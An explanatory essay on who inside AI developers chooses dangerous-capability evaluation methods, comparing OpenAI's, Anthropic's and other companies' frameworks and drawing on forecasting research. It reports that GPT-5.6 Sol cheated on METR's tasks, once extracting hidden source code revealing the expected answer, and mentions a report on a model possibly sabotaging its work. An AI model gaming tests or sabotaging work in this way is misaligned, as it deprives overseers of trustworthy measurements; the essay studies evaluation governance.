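# Who should choose capability and safety evaluation methods inside AI developers, and how expertise bears on that choice

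## What choosing an evaluation method involves

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also test for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. The results help them decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. Someone must first decide what to test, how hard to try to draw out the ability or behaviour, and which scores are cause for alarm. Those decisions can largely determine the conclusion before anyone runs the model.

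### Basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its safety or alignment). An evaluation method consists of the tasks, elicitation, scoring rule, comparison group and threshold used to reach a verdict. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities usually start from a threat model, a stated account of how a model could lead to a particular harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers pick a broad area of risk, write scenarios with subject experts, and derive tests from the scenarios. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards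 or take other action. Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are the published policies that contain these thresholds and link evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions.

Evaluators can test an existing model directly, but they must infer a future model's abilities from those of present models, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model passes a test, it can do at least what the test required. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better prompting or tools. Using evaluations to forecast requires further assumptions. The standard approach is to look for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. This works only if such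 precursors exist, evaluators can measure them, and enough time passes before the dangerous skill arrives. Barnett and Thiergart consider these assumptions poorly supported, because a single advance could bring both skills at once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran into both difficulties in 2026. It spent five months building a simulated company network, its hardest hacking test so far, and predicted that no model released that year would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong, and the test could not measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI stressed that its results were only a lower bound on capabilities.

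### One verdict, choice by choice

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development (R&D), or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That conclusion depended on a series of choices, most of which could have been made differently.

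METR started with the harm it was concerned about, a catastrophic loss of control. It concentrated on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thought capability was the more important limit on that harm for current models. A team worried about pathogens would have needed different tasks and experts.

No test can cover all of AI research, so evaluators pick a proxy task, a smaller task that should indicate how strong the ability they are worried about is. METR used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. Other proxies for the same ability give different results. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November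 2026 account of the company's own research, coding agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve finished models. An evaluator who tested only monitoring would report much greater research ability than one who tested only writing serving code.

METR has changed proxies since June. In September, it used five tasks to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, including a budget-limited AI R&D contest and a dataset of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR had added much longer and more open-ended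 tasks, and that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

The next step is to elicit the model's capabilities. METR combines a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps. It tunes this setup on a small set of tasks, then runs it six independent times on each task in a larger set, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. The setup can greatly affect the score. Barnett and Thiergart recount an older case involving CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The setup still matters for newer models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the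 puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" version.

Elicitation also takes time, and the developer controls how long an outside tester has access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio cut back the scope of its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators.

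A raw score then needs a comparison group. METR uses contractors, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who attempt the same tasks with as little context as a new hire would have. In January, one of the method's main authors noted in METR (2026) that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster. If METR used them instead, every task would count as shorter and every model would look weaker. The choice of group can matter more in biology. Frontier Model Forum describes some tests that compare novices who use a model against trained experts, and others that compare them against people who have only ordinary online resources. The novices might fall well short of the experts and still do far better than the people without a model, so the first comparison would be reassuring and the second would be alarming.

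### How the scoring rule moved the figure

METR expresses its results as a time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. To calculate it, METR times its contractors on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for some tasks it has only estimates). It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h the horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success is

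p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

which equals one half when t equals h.

GPT-5.6 Sol complicated this calculation by cheating at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated on its standard agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as set. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score such runs, and it published the result of each option.

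| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. There is a case for each rule. The standard rule counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, and such a run indeed does not show that the model can do the work. But the model might also have succeeded without cheating, so this rule may understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits real ingenuity, but not the kind the task was meant to measure. Discarding the run seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

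The choice of rule also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under either of the other rules but not under the standard one.

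METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. It instead based its verdict on the model on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Other choices in the method can have smaller or larger effects. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to METR's January post. Switching from software tasks to visual computer use, such as operating a screen, cuts measured horizons by a factor of 40 to 100.

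### The threshold and the readers

OpenAI had set the threshold, and METR gave its opinion on whether the model met it. An evaluator does not have to give such an opinion. METR examined similar questions in its work on Claude Opus 5.5, but stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. When a developer applies its own threshold, closely related models can fall on different sides of it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card (the report that accompanies a release), which places GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below it. Frontier Model Forum considers judging real danger from a score to be among the hardest parts of such assessments. How developers should set the threshold is a question of how to divide decisions between managers and specialists.

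The last part of the choice is who reads the result, and how much of it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Without that evidence, readers cannot check whether another method would have led to different conclusions.

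### Four kinds of expertise

These choices require different kinds of knowledge. Subject expertise, such as a virologist's, covers which laboratory step stops most novices and whether a test question captures it. Measurement expertise covers statistics and test design, including how many tasks are needed to support a claim, how discarding runs affects an estimate, and how to get the best performance from a particular model. Someone with only one kind of expertise can produce a poor evaluation. A statistician may precisely estimate performance on tasks that no attacker would need, and a virologist may write excellent questions whose scores don't distinguish between models. Test design is also not a routine skill that developers can hand to the models. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

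Forecasting is a third skill. AISI's staff knew their simulated network better than anyone and still misjudged how long it would remain too hard for models. One error doesn't establish how well they forecast in general, but it does show that building a hard test and predicting when a model will beat it are separate abilities. Forecasts are harder to make further ahead. According to METR's January post, changing a single assumption in one well-known model of AI timelines can shift the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on that assumption.

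The fourth kind of knowledge concerns the company's own decisions: what a delay would cost, which safeguards engineers can have ready by the release date, and how much remaining risk the company will accept. Managers usually have this knowledge, which test designers usually lack. One person rarely has all four kinds, and developers sometimes contract outside specialists to fill gaps in subject knowledge.

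### Four steps in a decision

If the knowledge is spread over several people, asking which of them should choose the method is too coarse a question. An older piece of economics offers a finer one. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, tried to explain why organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. They split a decision into four steps:

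- initiation, or proposing what to do;
- ratification, or choosing which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, or carrying them out;
- monitoring, or measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call the first and third steps decision management, and the second and fourth decision control. They argue that in large organisations much of the relevant knowledge is hard to pass from one person to another, so it is efficient to let the people who have it propose decisions and carry them out. Those people may also serve their own interests, so nobody should hold exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. Fama and Jensen were concerned with protecting people who have a claim on an organisation's profits. A wrong verdict on a dangerous model also harms outsiders who have no such claim, so their argument that well-arranged organisations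 outcompete others is less reassuring here. The four steps are still useful for sorting out who does what.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR proposed, adopted and applied its own rule on cheating, while OpenAI controlled access and could hold back parts of the text. If a developer ran the same test in-house, someone would propose counting cheating runs as failures, which takes skill in measurement and a close look at the runs. Someone with authority would then ratify the rule. Ratifying it before testing starts is a decision about method, but ratifying it once the three figures are known also decides the result.

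Carrying out the test requires judgement even under a fixed rule, because reviewers must decide whether each run involved cheating. METR has several people check the runs that its software and staff have flagged. Monitoring comes later and needs someone who will revisit a verdict when new evidence arrives. For example, a better scaffold showed that GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 5% on a test, could score 100%.

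## Who makes the choice at AI developers now

The large AI developers have published rules on who can approve the release of a model, but much less on who can approve the tests behind that decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff choose the evaluations, senior people read the results, and the chief executive makes the final decision on how to respond (at Anthropic, jointly with one other officer). Neither company's framework names anyone who must approve an evaluation method before staff use it.

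An executive who can stop a release does not necessarily control the tests that inform the decision. Suppose OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and its chief executive had received only one of the three time horizons. The chief executive could still have blocked the release, but whoever chose the rule for handling runs in which the model cheated would have determined which time horizon the chief executive saw.

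### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, covers three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published another framework aimed at new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI keeps a threat model and a set of capability thresholds for each area. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat models. OpenAI created the SAG in an earlier beta version of the framework to pool expertise and prepare the company's leadership and board for safety decisions. OpenAI writes little more than one sentence about the choice of tests: "Our team develops or adopts evaluations" that track each capability and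 indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or mention anyone who approves its choices.

The tests are either scalable evaluations or deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated and measure proxies for the dangerous ability. For each one, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached the capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and can include red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, and anything else the SAG asks for. OpenAI runs every covered model through the scalable evaluations before deployment, and the SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

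This order gives the automated tests a lot of influence. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. Suppose a model scores 75% on a biology test. The SAG could stop there if the indicative threshold were 80%, but the same score would be a warning if it were 70%. The people who set these thresholds therefore help decide which models are examined further, and OpenAI does not say who they are.

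The SAG can go against the scores, though. OpenAI describes the group's determinations as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how robust the evaluation methods were. The group can ask for a deep dive when it wants more evidence, and seek opinions from independent experts, who may know biology, for example, but not AI. So it can reject the result of a weak test, but only if it notices the weakness, and its main evidence is the report it receives.

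Appendix B of the framework sets out who can overrule whom. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI wants the group to have "a diversity of perspectives", but doesn't require any member to have training in measurement, forecasting or the subjects tested.

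OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises leadership but cannot block its decisions. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and release a model. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports and information. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, which is the strongest check in the framework but applies after leadership has decided. The committee could ask how staff chose a test, but OpenAI does not make this a routine part of its oversight.

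The framework specifies some parts of the method, and changing these does require approval. OpenAI says its evaluations should use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available. If it plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also try training the model further. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. On paper, a tester would therefore need a policy change to stop using the best scaffolds as a general practice, but could replace one set of biology questions with another without anyone's permission.

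The framework also requires OpenAI to judge, before any testing, whether it can measure a risk well. OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category, which it measures for each covered deployment, only if the capability meets five criteria. One is that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. If its staff conclude that no good test exists, OpenAI puts the risk on a list for further research instead. In version 2, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list, giving as one reason that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

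OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 names more roles but still doesn't describe what authority the Head of Preparedness has over tests. The SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership may all propose updates to the framework. OpenAI's legal function runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for oversight. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B.

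In the same document, OpenAI says it may be better to address harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations, by monitoring models after release than by evaluating them before it. This choice of method affects a whole category of risk. OpenAI gives its reasons and calls its approach exploratory, but does not say who made the choice.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers its deployed models together. (Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model.) A Risk Report goes through four steps:

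1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues comment on it, looking for "potential methodological weaknesses", gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the assessment is adequate, and what it means for development and deployment.
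4. They share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

Evaluation methods are explicitly considered at the second step, and the RSO and chief executive implicitly accept them at the third. Both steps happen after the evaluations have produced results.

Anthropic approves nothing in advance because it says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry give a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying which tests to use. Anthropic admits that this creates a difficulty, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

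The position goes back to version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that the new approach was more practical than having the board approve evaluations beforehand. Anthropic also replaced some numerical rules, including one that linked elicitation to 1% of a model's computing power, with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers.

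Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, kept on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), gives some evidence for this change. Staff had replaced the first version's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, although on one reading the policy required a formal update first. They believed the new tasks better tested the intended standard, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. One round of evaluations finished three days late because teams were improving their elicitation. The specified tasks had gone out of date within about a year, and the fixed schedule had conflicted with improving the tests.

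The review also shows a risk of leaving the method to testers. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities low, and began to track such gaps systematically. Although the company was judging its own lapses, the review shows that specialists who were free to choose the method left out techniques that Anthropic itself called basic.

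The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The job includes proposing changes to the policy, approving development and deployment decisions, making sure the work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the RSO both manages and controls decisions, though not alone. The chief executive also approves Risk Reports, and staff who suspect a breach can take it to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. About once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

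Anthropic's policy does not require the RSO or the chief executive, who make the final ruling on an assessment, to know about evaluation, though they may. Outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports must have significant expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and should know how such tests can mislead.

The board and the Trust mostly learn of a decision after the chief executive and RSO have made it. However, both must approve the Risk Report when Anthropic's case rests heavily on how little its models add to the risk from other developers' models. The Trust also receives regular briefings, which cover capability evaluations, and can request an outside review.

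The board has a more direct role in setting thresholds, because they are part of the policy, and the board approves policy changes after consulting the Trust. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. It described the research threshold as difficult to turn into something it could apply. The rule on board approval covered all three revisions, but it does not cover changes to the tasks, the elicitation or the scoring rule, which may change the verdict just as much, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

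Thresholds matter less when nobody can clearly measure whether a model has reached them, because the verdict then depends more on who makes the judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

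### Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. It predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and other companies may also have revised their frameworks since.

Google DeepMind once named three councils that governed its framework, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body decides. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders access to fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found xAI's account of how it decides on releases vague.

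Meta says more about where its tests come from. It holds threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and commits to designing new assessments when experts identify new scenarios. It also mentions a leadership team that takes part in decisions, but Stelling and colleagues found no role for the board or internal auditors.

At Amazon, the team that runs the evaluations reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon does not commit to reporting a result just below the threshold. If an evaluation method scores a dangerous model too low, these executives might therefore never receive a report on it.

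Microsoft delegates risk management to designated senior executives. Its framework also falls under the company's independent internal audit, which is unusual among the twelve. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedures.

The table puts the seven developers side by side. For the last five, "not named" means that Stelling and colleagues report no such role.

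| Developer | Who proposes methods | Who ratifies | Who monitors | What the framework leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An unidentified "team" | SAG approves threat models; chief executive or designee decides on releases | SAG; board's Safety and Security Committee | Who approves tests and indicative thresholds |
| Anthropic | Internal subject experts | Chief executive and RSO approve finished assessments; board approves changes to thresholds | Internal reviewers; board; Long-Term Benefit Trust; yearly outside check of procedure | Who, if anyone, approves a test before use |
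| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Unspecified governance bodies review changes to the framework | Which bodies these are |
| Meta | Participants in threat-modelling exercises | A leadership team takes part in risk decisions | Not named | Who turns a threat scenario into a test and approves it |
| Amazon | Not named; an evaluation team runs the tests | Senior leadership receives results above the threshold | Not named | Who checks results below the threshold |
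| Microsoft | Not named | Designated senior executives, for risk decisions | Internal audit | Whether the audit covers evaluation methods |
| xAI | Not named | Unclear | xAI reviews its own adherence | Who decides on releases, as well as on methods |

### How the frameworks score on challenge to management

Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and firm commitments score better than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic had the highest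 overall score at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

The "advisory and challenge" part of the governance group is the most relevant here. It gives equal weight to six things: an executive risk officer, a committee that advises management, a system for tracking risks, people who can advise and challenge management, regular reporting to senior management and the board, and a central risk function. The table compares scores for this part with scores for having a defined protocol for go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

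| Developer | Go/no-go protocol | Advice and challenge overall | People who can advise and challenge management |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 39% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 21% | 25% |
| Amazon | 75% | 14% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 14% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 13% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Five of the seven developers have a well-documented process for making release decisions, but none scores above 50% for having people who can challenge the managers who make them.

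OpenAI and Anthropic have similar overall scores but different arrangements. OpenAI earned 90% for having an advisory committee, the SAG, and nothing for a risk officer. Anthropic earned 75% for its risk officer, the RSO, and 10% for a committee. Stelling and colleagues gave the SAG half marks for its power to challenge, noting that leadership can decide without it. They could not tell whether the RSO is supposed to make decisions or challenge the people who make them. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.4 commits more firmly to internal criticism of risk assessments and might score better.

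These scores are for documents, and developers' actual practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. All of them were at SaferAI, which helped G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came third of the twelve, to write its framework.

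The assessment's more important limitation here is that none of its 65 criteria covers who inside a company chooses or approves evaluation methods. The closest criterion is whether third parties vet the evaluation protocols. No developer scored above 25% on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 10%. A developer could therefore raise its governance score considerably, for example by appointing a risk officer and an audit team, and still leave the choice of tests to unnamed staff.

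### Approval after the results are in

In practice, someone with authority always ratifies a method by eventually accepting a result that depends on it. The rule on cheating runs is an example. At OpenAI, the evaluation team would presumably choose the rule, and the SAG might learn of it from a note in the Capabilities Report. At Anthropic, the subject experts would choose it, and their colleagues could object during the internal review. The chief executive and RSO would then approve it along with everything else in the Risk Report. At both companies, the senior people would already have seen the model's score when they ratified the rule.

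OpenAI's indicative thresholds offer some protection because staff must set them before testing. But the SAG makes a holistic judgement, so it can depart from the thresholds afterwards in either direction. There is some evidence that OpenAI has used this freedom cautiously. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Neither of its frameworks requires it to do so in future.

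There are good reasons not to send every test to senior management for approval. Anthropic's experience suggests that a list of approved tests would soon be out of date, and having executives approve each change would slow the work down. Advance approval would improve the tests only if the approvers could tell a good method from a bad one, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires that ability of the people at the top of its process.

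## How well people without specialist training choose methods

There seems to be no published study of how well people inside AI developers choose evaluation methods. The nearest evidence comes from business forecasting, American courts and hiring, where researchers have tested or surveyed people who had to pick a method, judge one, or act on its result. Many of them had little specialist training, which in this section means training in statistics, test design or forecasting.

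How well they did depended heavily on the task:

- Choosing a method means picking one from a list of sound methods, such as two well-tested sets of biology questions.
- Vetting a method means judging whether it is sound at all, for example whether a hacking test gave the model good enough tools.
- Overriding a method means setting its result aside, for example by treating a model as safe although it scored above the indicative threshold.

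Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly vet and override, because they receive finished assessments and rarely see a list of alternatives.

### Choosing from a list of sound methods

Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, believed that theirs was the first study of how well people select a forecasting model by judgement. In their online exercise, 693 people each saw five years of data from 32 real monthly series and, for each one, chose one of four models to forecast the sixth year. All four were exponential smoothing models, a widely used family, and differed only in whether they included a trend and a seasonal pattern.

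About half the participants picked a model from a list. The others ticked boxes to say whether they saw a trend or a seasonal pattern, and the software selected the matching model. The researchers then compared the forecasts with the actual figures for the sixth year. They also compared participants with a standard algorithm, which selects the model that best fits the past data after penalizing complexity.

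The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better on both. The scaled error is a forecast's average error divided by the error from repeating the previous month's figure during the first five years.

| Way of choosing the model | Average percentage error | Average scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.5% | 1.10 |
| Algorithm | 24.6% | 0.97 |
| One person picking from a list | 23.5% | 1.03 |
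| One person ticking features | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Average of the algorithm's and one person's forecasts | 22.9% | 0.93 |
| Five people's choices combined | 21.7% | 0.90 |

Individuals did roughly as well as the algorithm, but which did better depends on the error measure. People beat the algorithm on percentage error, where it did no better than random choice. On scaled error, the algorithm beat the people who picked from a list and roughly matched those who ticked features. The researchers' choice of series had, if anything, favoured the algorithm, which identified the best model for half of the 32 series, compared with 36% of the larger collection they came from.

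Participants also avoided the worst of the four models significantly more often than the algorithm did, especially when they ticked features. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to look at where each forecast was heading and reject any that seemed unreasonable, whereas the algorithm uses only how well each model fits past data.

Participants' roles made almost no difference to how well they chose. The sample included 487 students, 90 forecasting practitioners and 44 researchers. Practitioners did significantly better than students in only one comparison, on scaled error when ticking features. Differences between participants accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in scaled error, while differences between the series accounted for 82%. Combining people's choices helped much more than experience did. Groups of five almost always beat the algorithm, whatever their members' roles.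 They did best when the models' forecasts were weighted by votes, and worse when only the most popular model was used.

This is weaker evidence about untrained people than it may seem, because many of the students were taking courses in forecasting or operations management. The comparison was often between trainees and practitioners. The researchers had also done the hardest part by supplying four reasonable models. Even choosing among them at random gave a percentage error of only 24.5%, compared with 21.7% for the best approach in the table. The study shows that experience adds little once someone has drawn up a good list of models.

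An AI developer could use this result when it has such a list. If measurement specialists have checked two biology tests and found both sound, a manager can probably pick the cheaper one without much loss. But the choice can sometimes change the conclusion, even when every option is defensible. METR's three rules for scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs were all defensible, but a manager's choice among them would have determined the verdict.

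Rejecting forecasts that look unreasonable is also risky when an ability is growing quickly. In *Research on Forecasting*, Armstrong (1986) describes asking 20 business students how thick a piece of paper would be after 40 folds. Thirteen guessed less than a foot, and nobody guessed more than 2,000 miles. For paper a tenth of a millimetre thick, the answer is about 68,000 miles. People who underestimate repeated doubling this badly would tend to reject a correct forecast of a fast-growing ability. Knowing the subject may not prevent this. AISI's own staff would have rejected a correct forecast that a model would break into their simulated network in 2026.

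### What people want from a method

People may also choose different methods because they want different things from them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yokum and Armstrong (1995) asked 322 people interested in forecasting to rate 13 criteria for selecting a method, from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (important). Respondents described themselves as researchers, educators, practitioners who prepare forecasts, or decision-makers who use them. The table shows some of the average ratings.

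| Criterion | Decision-makers (40) | Practitioners (133) | Researchers (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.20 | 6.10 | 6.39 |
| Flexibility | 5.85 | 5.63 | 5.54 |
| Ease of use | 5.84 | 5.39 | 5.47 |
| Ease of implementation | 5.80 | 5.36 | 5.24 |
| Reliability of confidence intervals | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Theoretical relevance | 3.72 | 4.43 | 4.81 |

Every group rated accuracy as the most important criterion, and the groups mostly agreed on the rest. Researchers and decision-makers differed most, but their ratings still had a correlation of 0.81. Decision-makers cared more than researchers about whether a method was easy to put into practice, and much less about whether it made theoretical sense. They cared at least as much as researchers about reliable confidence intervals.

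In a second, smaller survey, Yokum and Armstrong asked 27 people at a forecasting conference to rate seven criteria for particular situations. About 41% of the time, respondents rated another criterion at least as highly as accuracy. They did so more often when the task required many forecasts (46%) than when it required few (35%).

Both surveys recorded opinions rather than actual choices, and the respondents were interested enough in forecasting to join a society or attend a conference. Still, AI developers face the same pressure because they have to test many models, often within days. This makes an automated test attractive even if a slower one would be more accurate. OpenAI's practice of running automated evaluations first is reasonable if the quick test reliably predicts the slow test's results, but someone has to check this.

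Ease matters. In *Selecting Forecasting Methods* (2001), Armstrong warns that an accurate method does little good if people in the organisation reject or misuse it. He also describes a 1987 survey that illustrates what can go wrong when nobody with the right knowledge draws up the list of candidate methods. Only 7% of 59 practitioners forecast their competitors' actions by role-playing, in which people act out the parts of the companies involved. Among experts on methods, 61% of 18 forecasting specialists favoured role-playing, but only 20% of 15 marketing specialists did.

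The forecasting specialists were probably right about role-playing. Armstrong's 1986 review reports that role-playing gave correct predictions 70% of the time, compared with 20% for people who gave their opinions. The evidence covered only seven situations, and Armstrong was citing his own earlier book. But it suggests that marketing specialists, who knew the subject well, could overlook a better method of forecasting it. A virologist who designs a biology evaluation could also overlook a better method.

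### Vetting expert evidence in court

The most direct tests of vetting come from American courts. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for deciding whether scientific evidence was reliable enough to present at trial. The Court suggested that they consider whether the underlying theory could be shown to be false (its falsifiability), how often the method gives wrong answers (its error rate), whether other scientists had reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepted it. A judge making this decision is in a similar position to an executive who has to approve a specialist's evaluation.

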